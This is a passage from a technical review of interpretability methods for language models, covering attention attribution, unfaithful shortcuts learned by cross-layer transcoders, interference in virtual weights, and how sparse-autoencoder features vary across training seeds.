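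Another example shows how misleading edges can be when the graph leaves out the heads that carry them. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" have strong edges to the features that lead to the answer, and the differences between these inputs do not explain why the answers differ. The answer depends on which heads carry the edges. A match between banana and yellow raises the attention of one set of heads and lowers that of another, and a mismatch with red does the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

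These interventions are good evidence that the pairs affect attention and the answer, but the method only partly explains the softmax. It gives the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but a researcher must inspect them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

### From one prompt to a general rule

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined how attention heads in the same model behave on a wide range of text. One early-layer head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. On individual examples, the largest terms paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the other three digits, which suggested that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This limit had not been visible in the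 attention patterns or the feature pairs.

Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, such as the correct sentiment label for a text, using different features in each context. They think these cases may be instances of one general behavior, but they have no description of it precise enough to test.

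A third head followed a clearer rule, but only in part of its behavior. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest term involved a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had written to the position of the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, as the rule predicts. When the other African countries replaced "Ivory Coast", the median weight was only 0.27, so naming a country other than Zambia explains only part of the original 0.87.

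### Including the softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains the attention weight instead of the score. Its method, ACC++, splits a head's W_QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and does not use SAE features. A signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions.

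The method estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes the most important signals one at a time. After each removal, it recomputes the softmax over all positions, stopping once the weight falls below a threshold. The method therefore gives no credit to a signal that raises every score equally.

ACC++ produced smaller graphs than an earlier version of the method on sentences that name two people and end with a phrase like "John gave the bottle to", which the model must complete with the other person's name. In Gemma-2 2B, the average graph shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. In GPT-2 small, the number of edges fell from 639 to 154. The earlier version used a linear substitute for the softmax, but it also identified signals less precisely, so the different treatment of the softmax may account for only part of the reduction.

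In an automatic test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small counted as interpretable, as did 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test was lenient, since a signal passed if a language model matched a description of the signal to its strongest examples significantly more often than to random text.

The results for GPT-2 small support Ge and colleagues' finding that the order of the names changes which features are involved. One head copies the correct name in either order, but it finds that name through signals for the second item in a pair when the name comes second, and through more general signals about sentence structure when it comes first.

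ACC++ explains the attention weights, which a transcoder graph holds fixed. Unlike a transcoder graph, however, it does not trace what caused an MLP sublayer to produce a signal.

### Replacing attention layers

Explaining one head at a time can mislead if several heads perform a function together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* by training features on an 18-layer model, where each feature moves information between positions through a weighted combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. This is moderate evidence that single heads are the wrong units of analysis. But the features used the original model's attention patterns, so they could not explain how those patterns form.

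The same researchers also tried to replace whole attention layers and got some interpretable results, but they had serious problems with training. In another experiment, they tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but struggled to do so accurately with few active features. The reconstruction relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features.

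He, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with replacement layers in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write to a single direction. A TopK rule keeps only the most active heads at each token.

| Heads per layer | Original | Lorsa | Lorsa heads active per token |
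|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

In Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored about as well as SAE features on an automatic test of interpretability. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to work that the original model spreads over several heads. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, so together they identify the number as 36.

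Lorsa computes its own attention patterns on each prompt, so it does not need to freeze the originals. But explaining why a Lorsa head attends to a position still involves pairs of features, because its QK circuits have as many dimensions as those in the original heads. He and colleagues kept that many because performance fell sharply when they used fewer.

OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders so that a graph can include both attention and MLP features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia supports such graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the website lists the query and key features that contribute most, individually and in pairs. The 2025 joint report by Lindsey and colleagues had noted that nobody had yet reproduced attention-aware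 graphs on open models.

### Training a model to attend less

Another approach is to simplify the model's attention before explaining it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds an on-off gate to every connection between two positions in each attention head. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25.

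On a task that required copying a letter from an earlier sequence, 9 heads explained 90% of the retrained GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. In graphs made with cross-layer transcoders, explaining 90% of the attribution through attention took 3.4 times fewer heads per edge, and the analysis took several minutes per graph instead of several hours.

For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. With so few heads, the researchers could also examine the heads' queries and keys. The queries depended mainly on features for bracketed words, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large".

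The researchers still froze the attention patterns to compute the edges, so the graph leaves out the softmax. The circuits also come from the retrained model. The original GPT-2 makes similar predictions, but it may not use a larger version of the same circuit, since the retraining may have replaced one method with another.

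## Can a graph reproduce the outputs and still show the wrong steps?

A transcoder can also reach the original network's outputs by a different method, just as different algorithms can sort a list and get the same result. Transcoder training rewards only accurate outputs and few active features, so it doesn't require the steps to match.

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this became a serious concern when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation vector contains, so a poor SAE is unhelpful but not misleading about the computation. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so one that works differently from the MLP can mislead. Olah also notes that each transcoder must match the original network after a single nonlinear step, which limits this risk. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree after every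 step would probably be the same algorithm.

This safeguard is missing if transcoders are trained only to match the model's final output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders for a four-layer language model to match its predicted probabilities instead of its MLP outputs. In one version, every transcoder received the original model's activations. In the other, each received activations that contained errors from earlier transcoders. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP sublayer does should work about equally well with both kinds of input. The table gives the increase in prediction loss for per-layer transcoders.

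| Trained on | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |

CLTs showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that transcoders trained on activations with errors had learned both to imitate the MLPs and to compensate for those errors. Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs to match the MLP output of every layer, which leaves less room for such compensation, but other mistakes remain possible.

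### A transcoder that memorizes a data point

Olah's example is a network that returns the absolute value of every number in a list. It needs two ReLU neurons per number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists finds almost exactly these two features for each number.

Olah then made about 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The original network treats this list like any other, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it:

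output = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

This happens because the sparsity penalty favors fewer active features. The network's own method needs three active features for this list, while the memorized method needs only one. Whether memorizing features formed depended on the product of the penalty's strength and how often the list was repeated.

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On the repeated list, the feature has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If x₂ falls to 0.5, the strength falls to 0.5 and so do all three outputs. In the original network, only the second output would fall. An attribution graph for the repeated list would therefore connect x₂ and x₃ to the first output, although the network has no such connections.

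Transcoders are still better than SAEs at finding the parts of a computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two in a network where the exact vectors that active neurons add to the MLP output are known. The average cosine similarity between these true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for the transcoder than for the SAE. This test covers computation inside an MLP sublayer, but a CLT can also go wrong between one layer and the next.

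### A two-step computation that looks like one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates such a mistake in a network whose steps are known. The researchers set the weights by hand so that two MLP layers compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and the answer is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

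e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Every one of these nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, for which the answer is true:

| Neuron | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) | 1 |
| f | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) | 0 |
| g | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) | 0 |
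| h | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) | 1 |
| i | ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) | 1 |

The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, using about two active features per input, all in the first layer.

The CLT learned a lookup table of eight features. Four of them stand for the four inputs whose answer is true. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

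On the input above, a single feature is active. One of its decoder vectors writes the values of e and h to the first layer's output, and the other writes the value of i to the second layer's output. A simplified formula for this feature is

p = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

which equals 1 on this input and 0 on the other fifteen. The graph then runs from the four inputs to p and from p to i. In the network, e and h produce i, but in the graph all three are separate products of p.

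The reconstruction is perfect, so the graph has no error nodes, and its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1. But if a researcher intervenes by setting e to 0 before the second layer, the network computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and the answer changes from true to false. The graph wrongly predicts no change because it has no path from e to i.

Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, and they showed the right steps. The second-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was true. It could have read a, b, c and d instead, because the residual stream still contains them, but that would have taken four features rather than one.

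### Why training favors the shortcut

A CLT needs some active features in the first layer anyway, and letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the usual penalty. That penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of the feature's decoder vectors. If the feature has one decoder vector of length 1 in each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N rather than N.

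Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, and the constant inside the tanh is 1. Its penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. Adding a second decoder vector of the same length, which writes to another layer, raises the penalty by only 0.13, to tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. The faithful alternative to this shortcut, a separate feature in the second layer with the same strength and decoder length, would add 0.76. With a TopK rule, the extra decoder vector adds no penalty, because the rule limits only the number of active features.

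This also weakens Olah's safeguard. A CLT has to match the output of every layer, but it can do so while skipping a nonlinear step, by predicting the second layer's output from features it computed before the first layer ran.

A CLT can rely on shortcuts only to a point, because they usually need more features. A lookup table, for example, needs an entry for each combination of inputs. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a table is easy to learn. A language model has vastly more, and the researchers acknowledge that a CLT for one may have to represent the intermediate steps.

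### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs move computation into early layers, their early layers should have more active features than later ones. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

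They found a related pattern in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. For several dozen prompts, including memorized texts, invented sentences and passages from the internet, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

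Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that a graph is wrong. A CLT that correctly merged repeated copies of a feature into the earliest one would also have more activity in early layers. The Gemma comparison also used two public sets of transcoders that different groups had trained, which weakens it further.

The researchers' most detailed example is the MIT license, a standard software license that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%. The two kinds of transcoder suggest different explanations:

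- The per-layer graph combines features that promote forms of "sell" with features for lists of present-tense verbs. It suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a memorized correction.
- In the CLT graph, a "say sell" feature and a feature for the commas in the list connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. It suggests that the model has simply memorized the text.

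The researchers found nothing in the CLT that corresponded to the present-tense features. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 prompts without such lists. Setting the features to −0.7 times their strength made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". On a license the researchers made up, the same change shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

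This is good evidence that the present-tense features can control the form of the verb, both in memorized text and elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them to complete the MIT license, since a memorized path might produce "sell" without them. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the per-layer transcoders could be adding a step the model does not need. Because nobody knows the true circuit, the example shows only that the two methods disagree.

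### When merging layers helps

The ability to write to many layers is also the main reason to use a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for Copenhagen's country. The graph from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path where every feature stands for Copenhagen. Each feature activates a similar one in a later layer, a pattern called amplification. The CLT replaces the whole chain with features in layer 1.

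To compare whole graphs, the researchers compute how much of the tokens' influence on the output arrives through paths of each length. For example, if 70% arrived through paths of two steps and 30% through paths of three, the average would be 2.3. On a capital-analogy prompt, the average was 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the Copenhagen feature in one of the seven layers, an error node takes its place and the path ends there. A CLT avoids this because it needs to learn the feature only once.

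Even in this example, the CLT may have removed a real interaction. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model has this interaction too, the CLT is unfaithful here.

So a feature that writes to ten layers might stand for one thing that the network keeps repeating, or for a chain of different steps. A researcher cannot tell which from the CLT alone, and has to block the information that one layer passes to the next in the original network. If the layers only repeat each other, the network's behavior should stay the same. In the toy network it changes, because the second layer needs e and h. An intermediate result is also probably a separate step if it points in a very different direction from the final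 one, as e and h do from i.

### Does a shortcut matter if its predictions are right?

Some readers of the study objected that wrong steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of them suggested giving the toy network values other than +1 and −1 to see whether the CLT would fail.

The simplified formula shows what such a test might find. The sum of p and the three similar features for the other true inputs equals i on all 16 inputs, and also whenever a, b, c and d are all between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the sum and i can differ. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while all four features of the shortcut are 0. The trained CLT has extra features and might behave differently, but the example shows that a shortcut can match the network over a wide range of inputs and still fail outside it.

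Lange, one of the researchers, agrees that testing on new data would be useful but says it would not be enough. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly but use different circuits, one for repeated addition and the other for the method taught in school. In Lange's view, a CLT is meant to help people understand how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction does not achieve that.

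The two positions are closer than they seem, because an intervention is a kind of new input. Setting e to 0 while leaving a and b alone gives the second layer a combination of values that it never receives in normal use. A shortcut that predicts the model's answers to ordinary prompts well is enough for someone who only wants those predictions, but it will give wrong answers, even on familiar prompts, to someone who wants to edit the model or check whether it works through an intermediate calculation.

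### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is to change the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N times the penalty for writing to one, instead of √N times. The researchers considered this the most promising fix but had not tried it. Another person, who had used a similar penalty in CLTs for Qwen 3, reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors also varied more, which made the penalty harder to tune. This informal trial suggests that the length calculation is not the whole problem.

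Limiting how many layers a feature can write to would block the longest shortcuts. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Steps within those five layers could still disappear from the graph, and long amplification chains would again need several features. The researchers had not tested this either.

Olah's remedy is to compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes. Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the difference between their Jacobians (tables of rates of change):

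penalty = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Computing both tables in full would take too much computation, so training compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the memorized feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah presents this as a preliminary result and names two difficulties. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the Jacobian but do little else. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the MLP's Jacobian includes small responses that belong to those other features, and a good explanation should leave them out.

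The Jacobian can also be used to test existing transcoders. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, found that in the 18-layer model, the match between transcoders and MLPs seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match for six public transcoders on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity to the true Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a small set of the model's own neurons. Nearly all the match came from transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons.

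Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose a different replacement for the MLP, in which the units that switch on and off are matrices instead of features:

output = sum over t of φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

The activation rule φ determines how strongly matrix UₜVₜ applies to the input x. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, but a single matrix can respond in hundreds. With equal numbers of parameters and active units, the new method matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. In a separate test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it also had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders, even those trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

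This method makes the graph more complicated. The matrices do not write to a fixed direction, so they cannot serve as nodes as transcoder features can. The researchers instead use SAE features as nodes and label each edge with the matrices that carry it. Some of these labels make sense, but others seem redundant, such as a "France" matrix that carries the effect of a "France" feature on a "Paris" feature. The method also replaces one MLP sublayer at a time, so it cannot skip from one layer to another as a CLT can.

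A LessWrong post, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, tries to learn the connections during training. In its CLTs for Pythia-70M, a learned on-off mask lets each feature depend on only some of the earlier ones, and the same connections apply to every input. Each training step runs the CLT once on the original model's activations and once through the masked connections alone. An extra penalty keeps the second run close to the first, so that it does not develop a different mechanism.

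The results were ambiguous. Allowing more connections lowered the reconstruction error, and many features and connections looked interpretable, but the error stayed high and a large share of the features were never active. The typical feature still had around 100 connections in the version the author examined. The extra penalty also does not prevent the shortcut in the toy network, because the run on the original activations is an ordinary CLT and can skip steps in the same way.

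## Do the same connections appear on other inputs and with other sets of features?

An attribution graph describes one prompt using one trained set of features. A connection in it is evidence of a general mechanism only if it also appears on other prompts and would still appear if the features were trained again.

### Connections that hold on every prompt

In a CLT, the virtual weight is the part of a connection that does not depend on the prompt. Suppose feature s in layer 3 has strength a, and feature t reads from the residual stream at layer 6. Feature s adds a multiple of its decoder vectors d(3), d(4) and d(5) to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5. The stream carries all three additions to layer 6, where t takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e. If the normalization divisor is 1, the direct contribution of s to the score of t is

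a × (d(3) + d(4) + d(5)) · e = a × V

The virtual weight V is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between. If there are three decoder vectors, and their dot products with the encoder vector are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, V is 0.4. A source with a strength of 2 then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the target.

V leaves out the routes through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues considered computing a separate weight for each head, but these weights would be useful only alongside an account of where each head attends, and they would miss effects that pass through several heads in turn.

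### Large connections that never matter

For a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, even pairs that are never active together.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why superposition makes this unavoidable. In the pentagon example, the network only has to copy each of its five features, so the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. But the virtual weights are dot products between the five feature directions, so each feature also has a weight of 0.31 to two of the others and −0.81 to the remaining two. These extra weights are a side effect of fitting five features into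 two dimensions and don't help the network copy them.

The researchers trained a larger toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice, from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both versions, while the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other. When the task was more complicated than copying, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate the two kinds. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

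### Weighting by how often features are active together

Ameisen and colleagues filter out interference with target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), the correction mentioned earlier in connection with inactive features. TWERA multiplies the virtual weight by a weighted average of the source's strength across tokens, where each token's weight is the target's strength at that token.

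Suppose feature C is active on two of ten tokens, with strengths of 1 and 3, and feature A has the same strengths on those tokens. A's average strength, weighted by C's strengths, is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3) / (1 + 3) = 2.5, so a virtual weight of 0.4 gives a TWERA of 1.0. Feature B has a larger virtual weight of 3.0 but is inactive on both tokens, so its TWERA is 0.

Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as one for ultimate frisbee. But besides removing interference, TWERA ranks some connections with tiny virtual weights highly because the two features are often active together, so the ranking partly reflects which topics occur together in text.

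TWERA also handles inhibition badly. It gives a score of 0 to a feature that always switches C off. It understates the role of a feature that only weakens C, because it gives the least weight to the tokens on which that feature weakens C most.

### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested which virtual weights matter in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

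One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers measured two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities change when the weight is removed, and its helpfulness is how much the prediction loss rises. For a weight that adds an amount a to the logit of a single token with probability p, the effectiveness on one input is approximately

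½ × a² × p × (1 − p)

In an invented example, a weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, while a weight that adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.1, which is 500 times as much. So the softmax that turns logits into probabilities helps determine which connections matter, although it is not part of any connection. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

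Large virtual weights are not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promoted parts of Chinese characters and were very helpful. Across the whole model, the great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights by size, smallest first, raised the loss much more. TWERA gives similar results to effectiveness and takes less computation, so these findings give some support for using TWERA in larger models.

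Even after filtering, however, the graph was not readable by a person. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, which implies tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.4% of the weights, and that is still more than twice as many weights as the original transformer has parameters. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would help much and think researchers need a better set of features.

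### Connections across ten thousand additions

Another way to avoid interference is to study only the features involved in one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the CLT features that were active on at least ten of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between those features.

Most of these connections made sense without any correction for co-activation. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed the lookup table features, which feed features for properties of the sum. This is a general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Some lookup features also affect the answer directly. For example, the one for 6 + 9 promotes all numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers, so the CLT's account of addition is a collection of partial rules whose effects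 add up.

Addition is an unusually favorable case because the researchers could check exactly when each feature was active. Outside arithmetic, they report one similar success, in which features for harmful requests received input from features for many specific kinds of harm. Most other prompt-independent connections were hard to understand.

The result shows that the CLT uses one set of weights for many sums. It is weaker evidence about Haiku itself, because the interventions on addition described earlier used single prompts. The CLT's features also may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Ameisen and colleagues point to work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from the model's number vectors and found a few directions that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The CLT features similarly separate approximate size from exact digits,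 but they are not the same units as those directions.

### Training the features again

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds learn partly different features, so the features are not a fixed property of the network. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even with similar numbers of active features.

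Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as present in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features appeared either in almost every SAE or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The 75% figure is not directly comparable to the 30% figure, which came from a different model and dictionary size.

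Removing the stable features, those that reappeared, did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable features. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Taken together, the unstable features from one SAE covered nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another, so even these features were not just noise. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. A connection to an unstable feature in one SAE may then have no exact counterpart in the other, although a combination of connections has the same effect.

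### Transferring a graph from one seed to another

Li tested whether connections carry over in this way, using SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M trained from six seeds. In the matrix of connections, W = EJD, the encoder and decoder matrices E and D change with the seed, but the Jacobian J depends only on the model. Suppose each decoder vector of SAE pair A is a weighted sum of decoder vectors of pair B, and likewise for the encoder vectors:

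D(A) = D(B) M

E(A) = N E(B)

Then W(A) = N E(B) J D(B) M = N W(B) M, so a researcher can compute one graph from the other without matching each feature in one set to a single feature in the other. For example, suppose an upstream feature in A equals 0.6 times one feature in B plus 0.8 times another. If those two features have connections of 0.5 and 0.25 to some target, the feature in A has a connection of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5 to that target.

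In practice the sums are approximate, and Li allowed up to 32 vectors in each. The score is the share of the graph's squared size that the transfer reproduces. It is 1 if the transfer reproduces the graph exactly and 0 if it predicts no connections. The last column of the table compares two training runs that started from the same weights but received the data in different orders.

| Transfer from B to A | Different seeds | Same start, different data order |
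|---|---|---|
| All features, each matched with at most one other | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| All features, matched with combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Only A's active features, using all of B's features | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only A's active features, using only B's active features | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Matching features one to one loses most of the graph, but matching them to combinations of vectors recovers more than half. Some of that improvement comes from being able to combine so many vectors. When Li rotated B's vectors at random, which destroys any real correspondence, combinations still scored 0.13. Only 20% of the upstream decoder vectors closely matched a single vector, and 29% had no close match even when 32 vectors were combined. Of the downstream encoder vectors, 76% had no close match.

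The score rises to 0.85 on the features active in A, so most of the connections that a graph would display exist in B. The score falls to 0.47 when B's graph includes only the features active in B. The two SAEs often represent the same connection but differ in which features are active. Even when a feature had a very close partner in the other SAE, the partner was active at the same position only 84% of the time.

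Most of the drop comes from features just below the TopK cutoff. Adding back the 10% of B's inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two researchers with equally good SAEs could therefore draw noticeably different graphs of the same prompt, and much of the difference would come from the activation rule rather than the connections.

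These results come from TopK SAEs at one pair of layers in a small model. The share of closely matching features was still rising with training, so more features might match if the SAEs were trained for longer.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

Two SAEs trained with different seeds might find the same features because both describe the same pattern in the text, so their agreement would not prove that the network uses those features. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's activity, from features of the model, which are the units the model computes with.

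In their example of colored shapes, where an SAE learns combinations such as "red square", suppose a later feature responds to anything red. A graph of the network's own features has one edge to it, from "red", while a graph of the SAE's features has two, from "red square" and "red circle". With ten shapes, the SAE graph would have ten edges, and a reader would have to compare them all to discover that shape makes no difference.

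One reader replied that this does no harm. The edges from "red square" and "red circle" together cover every red object, so they give the same result as an edge from "red". On this view, the network does not use human concepts anyway, and a description in different units can still be correct. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defense would apply to single neurons, which describe a layer's activity with no error. Researchers train SAEs to find units that make the computation simple, so a set of features does not serve that purpose if people still have to do the simplifying themselves.

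The reader is right about the objects the SAE was trained on. But if no red triangles appeared in training, the SAE would have no feature specific to them, and the graph would give the reader no reason to expect the later feature to respond to one. The choice of units therefore matters most for predictions about new inputs.

Other readers suggested testing features by intervention. If changing a feature changes the output as expected, the network presumably uses it. The researchers agreed that this gives some evidence, but a direction merely close to one of the network's own features would also pass this test. So would "red square", since changing it also changes the information about redness that later layers receive.

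Sparsity also does not show whether the network uses separate features or combinations of them, because SAE training favors the description with fewer active features, regardless of which one later layers use. Chughtai and Bushnaq point out that SAEs do not always learn combinations. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, separate features need 3 + 3 = 6 active units and combinations need 3 × 3 = 9, so training favors the separate features, even though the network might still use the combinations.

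Transcoders partly share this weakness. One reader imagined activations that lie along a complicated curve and an MLP that only rotates them. A transcoder could learn a separate feature for each short piece of the curve and reproduce the MLP's output well. Its graph would show many specific connections, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to every activation.

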